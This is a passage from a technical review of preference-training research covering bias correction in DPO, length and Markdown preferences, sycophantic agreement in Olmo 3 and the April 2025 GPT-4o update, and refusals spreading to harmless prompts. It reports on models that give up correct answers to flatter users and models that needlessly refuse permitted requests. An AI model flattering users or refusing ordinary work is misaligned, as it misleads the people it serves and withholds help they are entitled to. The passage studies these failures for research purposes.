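To test the method against a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset from 7,177 UltraFeedback pairs. They ended most responses with a signature, using first names recognisable as a woman's or a man's and typical of either black or white Americans. In some pairs, the two responses differed only in the name, so nothing else about them could affect the vote.

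Sixty simulated annotators then cast four votes on each pair, based on the original quality scores plus a personal bias. On average, they favoured woman-coded and black-coded names by about 1 in log-odds. They broadly agreed about woman-coded names, but one group of 20 leaned against black-coded ones. The reference models for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B both chose each kind of name about equally often.

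The table shows the probability that each model gives to woman-coded and black-coded names in a signature, averaged over three runs. "Removed" is the share of DPO's shift from the reference model that a method undoes. The BA-DPO rows use a single θ per attribute.

| Model | Method | Woman-coded | Removed | Black-coded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | Reference | 0.50 | | 0.52 | |
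| | DPO | 0.96 | | 0.99 | |
| | BA-DPO | 0.55 | 89% | 0.61 | 81% |
| | Group-DRO | 0.93 | 8% | 0.94 | 11% |
| Llama, 8B | Reference | 0.47 | | 0.52 | |
| | DPO | 0.97 | | 0.99 | |
| | BA-DPO | 0.49 | 95% | 0.56 | 93% |
| | Group-DRO | 0.95 | 4% | 0.90 | 18% |

DPO turned a near-even choice into a near-certainty, even though 1,000 training steps were too few to reach its theoretical optimum. For the small model, the votes on pairs that differed only in the name implied a shift of about 9.5 in log-odds towards woman-coded names, and DPO shifted the model by about 3.4. BA-DPO removed most of the bias, and a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as DPO's with the signatures removed. The corrected models also stayed closer to the reference model, with about two thirds of DPO's KL divergence. A check on Mistral-7B gave similar results.

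Group-DRO is designed for annotator groups that disagree, and gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. It can't remove a bias that every group shares, because each group's votes push the model in the same direction. EM-DPO, which trains a separate model for each assumed type of annotator, also left the woman-coded share at 0.92. It lowered the black-coded share to 0.70, but with a wide margin of error, and partly because one of its models had the opposite bias.

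The two versions of BA-DPO produced almost identical language models. This makes sense because a language model isn't given the identity of the annotator who cast each vote, so it can learn only the bias that annotators share. The individual deviations could still help a developer find unusually biased annotators, since they correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the biases the researchers had planted.

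The test favours BA-DPO because the simulated votes follow exactly the equation that BA-DPO assumes. The figures also describe probabilities over a fixed list of 89 names, not the signatures that users would see. Ordinary sampling discards unlikely tokens, and many black-coded names start with the same token, which makes them less likely to be discarded. In sampled answers, the small reference model used a black-coded name in 79% of its signatures, BA-DPO in 91% and DPO in almost all. By that measure BA-DPO removed less than half of the shift, but the measure is crude because DPO is already close to the maximum.

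### What the votes leave open

BA-DPO needs to separate bias from quality, which votes alone can only partly do. Ferrara and colleagues prove the exact limit. If one annotator picks longer answers more often than another when judging the same pairs, the difference between their biases can be estimated. The same is true of any two annotators linked by a chain of shared comparisons, as long as the responses in those comparisons differ in the relevant attribute, such as length.

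This method can't estimate the average level of bias. Suppose everyone picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time. This could be because length makes an answer better by 1 in log-odds and nobody is biased, or because length adds no value and everyone has a bias of 1 towards longer answers. Any split between the two predicts the same votes, so collecting more votes doesn't help.

The choice between these explanations strongly affects the model. Moving an amount $c$ from the bias to the reward leaves the predicted votes unchanged but multiplies the model's odds in favour of the attribute by $e^{c/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, treating a tenth of the preference in this example as quality multiplies the odds by 2.7, and treating all of it as quality multiplies them by 22,000.

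The developer therefore has to decide how often the trained model should show the attribute. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate, including any existing bias. For names, a developer might instead set a target of 50%. Length has no such natural target, since a longer answer is sometimes better. A third option, which Ferrara and colleagues leave for future work, is to collect a small set of votes from people known to be unbiased.

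The default depends on the bias parameters learning faster than the language model, so that they account for the shared preference first. The loss itself doesn't guarantee this. In a test on the small model, the researchers trained a set of added weights at two learning rates. At the lower rate, BA-DPO removed 93% of the shift towards woman-coded names and 84% of the shift towards black-coded ones. At four times that rate, these figures fell to 72% and 55%, although the estimated bias towards woman-coded names was nearly the same. The language model had taken up part of the bias before θ could grow. A developer who applies the method to a new model would have to check these speeds again.

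Further training can move a model towards a target share of names even after ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues had the small DPO model answer new prompts, then made pairs from its answers by changing only the name. They trained on each pair in both orders, with a fixed offset in the loss and no annotators. The first offset was too weak and left the probabilities of woman-coded and black-coded names both near 0.75. After calibration, these averaged 0.50 and 0.47 respectively over three runs.

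### Length and Markdown with real annotators

Ferrara and colleagues took real votes from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each comparison. It holds 30,847 judgements, excluding ties. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One response was long in 59% of the judgements, and it won 73% of those. The LLM-jp-4 team removed pairs by a similar rule, which would discard more than half of these judgements.

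The researchers measured answer length and what they call the held-out gap. To calculate the gap, they used the trained model's margins to predict new votes, then subtracted the accuracy on pairs of similar length from the accuracy on pairs with a clear length difference. A positive gap suggests that the model has learned to favour longer answers, and a negative gap that it favours shorter ones.

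| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 points | 378 | 9.5 points |
| BA-DPO, single θ | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens for the small model and 68 for the larger one. BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of this increase, depending on the version. It also removed most or all of the gap for the small model and at least half of it for the larger one.

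Some of the remaining length may be justified. Some may also remain because BA-DPO counts a response as long only if it is at least 1.5 times the length of the other, and makes no correction otherwise. Annotators seem to favour the longer response in many of the uncorrected pairs too, and the model still learns this preference.

A model can have a small gap without having learned what annotators value besides length. In an earlier set of runs on the small model, DPO's margins predicted 64% of votes when the answers clearly differed in length but only 52% when they didn't, barely better than guessing. The DPO model had therefore learned little about these annotators' preferences beyond length. BA-DPO's accuracy was 53% when lengths clearly differed and 52% when they didn't. It had lost the preference for length without getting better at recognising what else the annotators valued.

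It is also hard to tell whether the shorter answers are any worse. For the small model, the reward model gave BA-DPO and DPO the same score. For the larger model, it gave BA-DPO 6.1 and DPO 6.5, but its scores rose with length across all the methods, so the difference may be due only to length.

SamPO reduced the gap somewhat but made answers longer than DPO did, contrary to what Lu and colleagues report. This is possibly because summing fewer tokens gives smaller margins, so pairs keep more of their weight and training moves the model further. Consistent with this, SamPO's KL divergence from the reference was higher than DPO's. Group-DRO changed almost nothing, as with the signatures.

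Annotators favoured responses with Markdown (symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) about as strongly as longer ones, at 0.98 in log-odds against 0.99, but DPO hardly raised the share of answers with Markdown. For the small model it rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. The gap rose to 6.6 points, so the model had learned the preference without clearly using Markdown more often. BA-DPO reduced the gap to almost zero for the small model and by half for the larger one. Two attributes with the same vote share can therefore affect a model's answers very differently. This may be partly because only 26% of the judgements compared a response with Markdown to one without, while 59% compared responses that clearly differed in length.

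### Overcorrection and the move to another attribute

R-DPO removed more of the added length than BA-DPO did, 77% at the smaller size and 89% at the larger. But its gap was negative at both sizes, which means it had replaced a preference for longer answers with a preference for shorter ones. Anyone looking only at answer length would have missed this and judged R-DPO's result to be better.

The likely cause is that R-DPO's offset grows in proportion to the difference in tokens, whereas the annotators' preference for longer responses hardly grew with length. That preference was 0.99 in log-odds for responses at least 1.5 times as long as their partner and 1.05 for those at least three times as long. With α = 0.005, a pair of 450 and 150 tokens gets an offset of 1.5. This exceeds 1.05, so the model can fit the votes only by favouring the shorter response.

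At α = 0.02, which Ferrara and colleagues give as the published strength, the offset for the same pair is 6. In a single run with the small model, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. On held-out pairs with a clear length difference, the model's margins predicted only 29% of the annotators' votes, far worse than guessing, because the model usually favoured the shorter response while the annotators usually chose the longer one. The reward model also scored the trained model's answers below those of the reference. The share of answers with Markdown, adjusted for length, rose to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO. Training could no longer match the annotators' preferences by making answers longer, so it increased another feature that they liked.

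The same problem appears in the signature data when BA-DPO corrects only one attribute. In a run where only woman-coded names were declared, the probability of a black-coded name stayed at 0.99, and the correction removed just 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names instead of about 89%. The model had concentrated its signatures on the names of black women, so its uncorrected preference for black-coded names also kept woman-coded names likely. BA-DPO therefore depends on the developer listing every attribute that matters, and on a program being able to detect each one.

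Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general risk of correcting one bias at a time in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, not DPO, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Runs without the penalty showed none of this damage, so the penalty caused it. This may be because expressions of doubt lengthen an answer, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

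Corrections to the judges can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, sometimes prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. If a developer uses such a model to label preference pairs, brevity becomes the feature that marks the winning answer.

Standard tests can miss these failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a shift to another attribute, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on what the model writes after training, which a fixed set doesn't include. They recommend training models with and without the correction and comparing their answers for accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published corrections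 they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

BA-DPO's results on real annotators also fall short of that standard. Ferrara and colleagues generated answers from the trained models, but they corrected length and Markdown in separate runs and did not report how the length-corrected models used Markdown. They also did not measure confidence or factual accuracy. There is good evidence from three models that the correction removed about half the added length, but whether some of the pressure moved to other features remains untested.

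## Agreement with the user, and training against it

Agreement with the user can also distinguish winning answers from losing ones. Researchers call it sycophantic agreement when a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects without offering new evidence. For example, a model might correctly say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then change its answer to Sydney when the user replies, "I don't think that's right."

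Preference pairs can teach a model to agree with the user in two ways. The people who judge the responses may favour those that agree with the user, and DPO then amplifies that preference as it does a preference for long answers. Or a developer may take every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another. The trained model can then learn differences between the two models that no judge considered, including how easily each gives in to the user.

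### When judges reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that people reward agreement. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the human choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a response being chosen. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

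A preference for agreement six points above an even split is enough to matter under DPO. If agreement wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11, so a model that had agreed half the time would agree 92% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $q$ be the share of the reference model's responses that endorse it. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ the average over those that correct the user. (The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.) The optimal model agrees with probability $q'$, where

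$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when $M_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger of the two. The result describes RLHF, and DPO shares the same theoretical optimum.

When β is very large, whether training makes the model agree more or less depends only on the average rewards of agreeing responses and corrections. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses have the higher average reward if their log-odds of beating a correction are positive on average, which isn't guaranteed even if they win most comparisons. Suppose all corrections are equally good, and nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so training with a very large β makes the model agree slightly less. At β = 0.1, however, the exponential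 puts nearly all the weight on the better agreeing responses, and a model that had agreed 10% of the time would agree 85% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers led to more agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it, and to less on the others. When Sharma and colleagues had earlier optimised answers against the preference model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy had likewise increased and others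 decreased. None of these experiments used DPO.

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction. Whenever $M_{\text{agree}}$ exceeds $M_{\text{correct}}$, the developer subtracts $\beta \log(M_{\text{agree}}/M_{\text{correct}})$ from the reward of each response that endorses the false belief. This restores the reference model's rate of agreement, and they proved that no other way of restoring it changes the trained model less. In DPO, the same penalty would become an offset to the margin, like R-DPO's length penalty. They haven't tested the correction in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs.

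### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product involved reinforcement learning with user ratings, not DPO. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, a wider set of behaviours than giving up a correct answer. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

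OpenAI trained the update with several reward signals at once, including a new one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. A shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. We can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings, because OpenAI published no comparison of runs with and without the new signal, and it says that changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have contributed.

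OpenAI's tests before launch did not detect the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. User preference trials are a weak check for sycophancy because a bias towards agreement raises both the trial results and the training reward.

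### When one model writes every winner

Olmo 3 became more sycophantic in training even though the judges did not reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) could find the stage responsible because Olmo 3's developers had released the training data and the model after each stage.

In their test, the model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The user then objects with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", and the model answers again. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first, so any changed answer was wrong. Only 7% of MMLU's questions met that condition, and they are mostly easy.

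The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave up its correct answer in 12.5% of these exchanges after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the reinforcement learning that followed. The rates depended heavily on how the challenge was worded. After DPO, they ranged from 0% for the mildest objection to 92% for the most effective one.

The DPO data have three parts. About 125,000 pairs come from delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model separately on each of the two large parts. The delta-learning pairs raised the rate to 38.1%, higher than the full dataset did, and the GPT-judged pairs raised it to 21.1%.

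Almost nothing in the data resembles the test. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. None of the 11 chosen responses gives way to a false objection.

Blank and colleagues also checked whether the chosen responses generally agreed with users more than the rejected ones did, by having Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response endorsed the user's view. About 6% of the responses in each group endorsed it. When the user held a false belief and only one response in a pair endorsed it, that response was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Training on these labels still more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in.

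### Why the teachers' rates predict the student's

Blank and colleagues explain the increase by the difference between the two models that wrote the responses, which they call teachers. Suppose that teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$. Given a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the chance that $y$ is the chosen one is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} - \log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right)$$

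This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward, so DPO rewards a response according to how many times more likely the chosen teacher is to write it than the rejected teacher. The formula includes neither the response's quality nor how common it is. If teacher C gives in to the user a fraction $s_C$ of the time and teacher R a fraction $s_R$, the reward for giving in is roughly $\log(s_C/s_R)$.

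Qwen3-32B gave in on 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3-0.6B on 0.6%, so both rates are low but the ratio is about 22 to 1. A student could reach 38%, far above either teacher, because DPO pushes it in the direction of the difference between the teachers and doesn't stop at the better teacher's behaviour.

To test the prediction, the researchers had nine models from three families write new responses to the same prompts, then trained 15 more students on different pairings within each family. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows nine of the pairings. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5%.

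| Chosen / rejected teacher | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B / 0.6B | 5.3% / 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B / 1B | 44.9% / 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 3B / 1B | 26.3% / 24.2% | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
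| Llama 3 1B / 8B | 24.2% / 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The ratio predicts the size of the effect better than the plain difference does. The two Olmo 2 teachers differ by 19 points, and the 14B and 0.6B Qwen3 teachers differ by less than 5. The Qwen3 pairing still had a much larger effect.

The first and last rows use the same prompts and responses with the labels reversed. The original labels gave 38.1% (35% in the paper's main text) and the reversed labels gave 0.6%, so the direction of the labels must have caused the difference. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, because it also trains the student to prefer the weak teacher's answers. The student's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it wrote long answers that the test cut off before they named an option.

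The larger models in these families are usually more sycophantic, so the effect of a teacher's sycophancy rate is hard to separate from that of its general ability. The two Olmo 2 models are an exception, since the smaller one gives in more often. The student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses, which is consistent with the rates. Other rows don't fit the ratio well. With Qwen3 4B chosen over 14B, the student's rate fell by half, although the 4B model gives in slightly more often. With Llama 3 3B chosen over 1B, the student's rate rose to 21.9%, although the teachers' rates are nearly equal. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models also seems to affect the student's rate.

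Another limit of the derivation is that it gives the reward only for responses to prompts like those in the data, which contain almost no objections from users, but the teachers' rates come from a test made up entirely of objections. It remains unexplained why the student extends the difference from one setting to the other, and the correlation is the main evidence that it does.

The effect isn't specific to the DPO loss. Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model with KTO, ORPO, SimPO, a version of IPO and two forms of APO, another contrastive method. All six produced rates of at least 32%. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Imitating the chosen responses therefore has some effect, and contrasting them with the rejected ones adds more.

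### Why filtering failed

If a small number of bad pairs caused the increase, a developer could find and remove them. Blank and colleagues first looked for such pairs by comparing directions in the model's internal activations. They measured how the activations on the test questions changed between SFT and DPO, and how the activations for the chosen response in each training pair differed from those for the rejected one. They then removed up to 60,000 pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the overall change, but this hardly reduced the rate. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

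They then looked for pairs with an unusually strong signal. They instructed the model to yield to social pressure, and scored each pair by how much more this instruction raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs should have produced an especially sycophantic student. With Olmo 3's own settings, the student was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs, and with more aggressive settings the difference was under 3 points. The same procedure did work on an older preference dataset that didn't use delta learning.

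These failures make sense if every pair carries a little of the difference between the teachers. Random subsets of the delta-learning pairs support this view:

| Random pairs used | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's rate | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the released model. Even if the filter had removed all 60,000 suspect pairs from the delta-learning part, about 65,000 of that part's pairs would have remained, enough for a rate of around 30%. Because the signal is spread so evenly, a filter can't remove much of it without also removing most of the data.

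### Using many teachers, and the Tülu 3 check

Changing who writes the responses worked better than filtering. In the GPT-judged part of the data, many models supply both chosen and rejected responses, so the average rates of giving in to the user are closer for the two groups. When Blank and colleagues weighted each model's rate by how often it appeared in each group, the result fitted the trend from the single-teacher pairings. The rate still rose to 21.1%, perhaps because stronger models have their responses chosen more often and also tend to give in more often.

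The researchers repeated the check on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, whose original DPO data also came from a pool of models with a GPT judge. The model's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO on those data. The researchers then kept the Tülu 3 prompts but used Qwen3-32B to write new chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B to write new rejected ones. Training on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 27.0%, and training the same model on the Olmo 3 data gave 28.6%. They could not calculate the average rates for the original Tülu 3 data because the dataset doesn't record which model wrote each response.

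This is good evidence that DPO doesn't by itself increase sycophantic agreement and that the source of the responses matters. But the harm appeared only when the user objected without proposing an alternative. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges in which the user names a specific wrong answer. Olmo 3 gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, but its rate could hardly have risen. Tülu 3's rate could have risen, but it fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after DPO on the Qwen3 responses. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and students with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

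A developer who uses delta learning should choose two teachers with similar rates of giving in, or draw on a large pool of teachers. Running the two-turn test on the teachers first takes little work compared with generating 125,000 pairs.

### Training a model to hold its ground

A more direct approach is to build pairs in which the user objects to a correct answer, the chosen response keeps that answer, and the rejected response changes it. Because keeping the first answer is always preferred in these pairs, the model may overcorrect and learn never to change its answer, even when it is wrong and the user has good evidence.

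Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this with DPO. They measured unsupported yielding, which is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?", and rational updating, which is how often a model corrects a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supports the right one. They used four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and arithmetic word problems (AQuA). Before training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 70.5% of the time on average and updated 60.7% of the time.

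They built one set of pairs that rewards resisting pressure and another that rewards accepting evidence, and trained each model on either set or on both. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, where a good result is negative for yielding and positive for updating.

| Dataset | Yielding, pressure pairs only | Updating, pressure pairs only | Yielding, both sets | Updating, both sets |
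|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure removed most of the model's ability to use evidence. When the same note was presented as the user's own claim, updating fell by 48.9 points there and by 53.2 on AQuA. On PopQA, resistance to pressure and updating both improved, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Across all the models, training on pressure pairs reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of those 12 it made updating worse under at least one of the two framings. The other four cases were all from Qwen3-8B, which yielded only 17% of the time before training and more often afterwards.

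The opposite imbalance makes a model yield too easily. Training Llama-3.1-8B only on pairs that reward accepting evidence raised its updating on AQuA by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding by 11.7 points.

When the model is trained on both sets, the chosen response sometimes keeps the first answer and sometimes changes it, so neither behaviour is always preferred. The model then has to distinguish evidence from mere insistence. Balancing the data in this way worked best of the remedies tried, but Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours still didn't improve together in 7 of 16 cases.

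Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs without DPO, both with SFT on the chosen responses and with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. One reason may be that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence share parts of the model. On TruthfulQA, of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding, 32 to 45 were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. The activation changes caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions. When they removed the shared component from the two steering vectors, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5, but this gain appeared only on TruthfulQA.

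### Is giving in a form of learning from context?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using newer models and no DPO. They added a claim to factual questions and varied who made it. Models adopted the claim more often from a source they had reason to trust, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. These results count against the idea that models give in mainly to please the user. The researchers argue that models revise their answers in response to whatever the prompt contains, and give unsupported assertions too much weight.

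A model that resists users may resist everyone. On a set of questions where the user's claim was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the claim came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. A test that measured only how often a model yields to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead, although it also ignored most of the reliable corrections.

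A comparison between two models can't show what caused this, since one might be more confident in its answers. The researchers therefore also changed the behaviour of individual models, using system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, on two open models, activation steering. Deference to the user and acceptance of credible sources both fell, and the two drops were correlated at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

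In a final experiment on the two open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of several billion weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving in to users and that other tasks didn't need. The models gave in less often and did about as well as before on general benchmarks, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of accepting such corrections, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. This partial overlap leaves some hope of separating the two behaviours, though the researchers offer no method for doing so.

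Their account may also help to explain the Olmo 3 result. A 32-billion-parameter model probably makes better use of its prompt than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Pairs that contrast the two models' responses could therefore train a student to respond more strongly to context in general, including users' objections. This would explain why the student gave in more often after training on pairs that contained almost no objections. If this is right, the student should also have become better at accepting valid corrections. Blank and colleagues tested only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

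## Refusals and other feedback applied where it does not belong

Training on pairs that reward keeping a correct answer made some models ignore good evidence, because no pair showed when an answer should change. The same can happen with any behaviour that suits only some prompts. If a developer supplies pairs only for those prompts, a model can fit the data equally well by applying the behaviour there or everywhere.

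A small model of refusal makes this concrete. Let $m(x)$ be the implicit reward of refusing prompt $x$ minus that of answering it, and suppose that training can change it only through two numbers:

$$m(x) = a + b\,h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, so $a$ is a general tendency to refuse and $b$ is an extra tendency to refuse harmful prompts. If every pair has a harmful prompt and a refusal as the chosen response, the DPO loss depends only on the sum $a + b$, so gradient descent from zero raises both numbers equally. When the sum reaches 1, $a$ is 0.5, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of refusing a harmless prompt by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that had refused 1% of harmless prompts would now refuse 60% of them, even though no pair contained a harmless prompt.

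We can now add an equal number of pairs with harmless prompts, in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. The loss on these pairs rises with $a$, so training raises $b$ and pushes $a$ below zero. Pairs that compare two helpful answers would change neither number, because neither response is a refusal. Real models can distinguish prompts in many more ways, but the example leads to a testable prediction that harmless prompts should help most when the rejected response is a needless refusal.

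### Three sets of prompts for one instruction

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University studied the problem in *RLVF*, using feedback much milder than a safety rule. They collected 100 one-sentence instructions, each meant for only some prompts. They wrote half of the instructions themselves and GPT-4 wrote the rest. One instruction asked for code without explanation in answer to specific Python questions. The researchers first put each instruction into the prompt of Mistral-7B-Instruct and told the model to apply it only where relevant, but the model often applied it elsewhere too.

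Their training method, C3PO, uses three sets of prompts for each instruction:

| Prompt set | Example | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | A request for a basic queue class in Python | A pair: the answer revised to follow the instruction beats the original answer |
| Near scope | A question about C++ libraries for trees | Its own original answer |
| Out of scope | A question about the date of the Haitian revolution | Its own original answer |

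GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from a public dataset. The model itself writes and revises the answers, so the method needs no human labels beyond the instruction. The loss combines DPO on the first set with the SFT loss on the other two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

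The two SFT terms penalise the model for drifting from its original answers on prompts where those answers should not change. Near-scope prompts matter most for teaching the model where the feedback stops applying, because they resemble in-scope prompts in wording or topic.

The DPO term needs a limit of this kind. The revising model and the original model play the same roles as the two teachers behind Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, so DPO amplifies the difference between them. If an instruction raises the share of code-only answers from 20% to 30% and affects all such answers equally, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 would give code-only answers 98% of the time. Plain DPO does not determine how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

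In the next table, adherence measures how much better the model follows the instruction on in-scope prompts than it did originally, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spread is the average size of the change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and is ideally zero.

| Method | Adherence | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
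| SFT on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| SFT, plus original answers on other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced spread by 70% and adherence by about a sixth. It improved on plain DPO in both. Plain DPO's spread score was higher than its adherence score, but the two aren't directly comparable, because spread counts changes in either direction, while changes for better and worse cancel out in the adherence score. Part of DPO's spread may therefore be general damage to the model.

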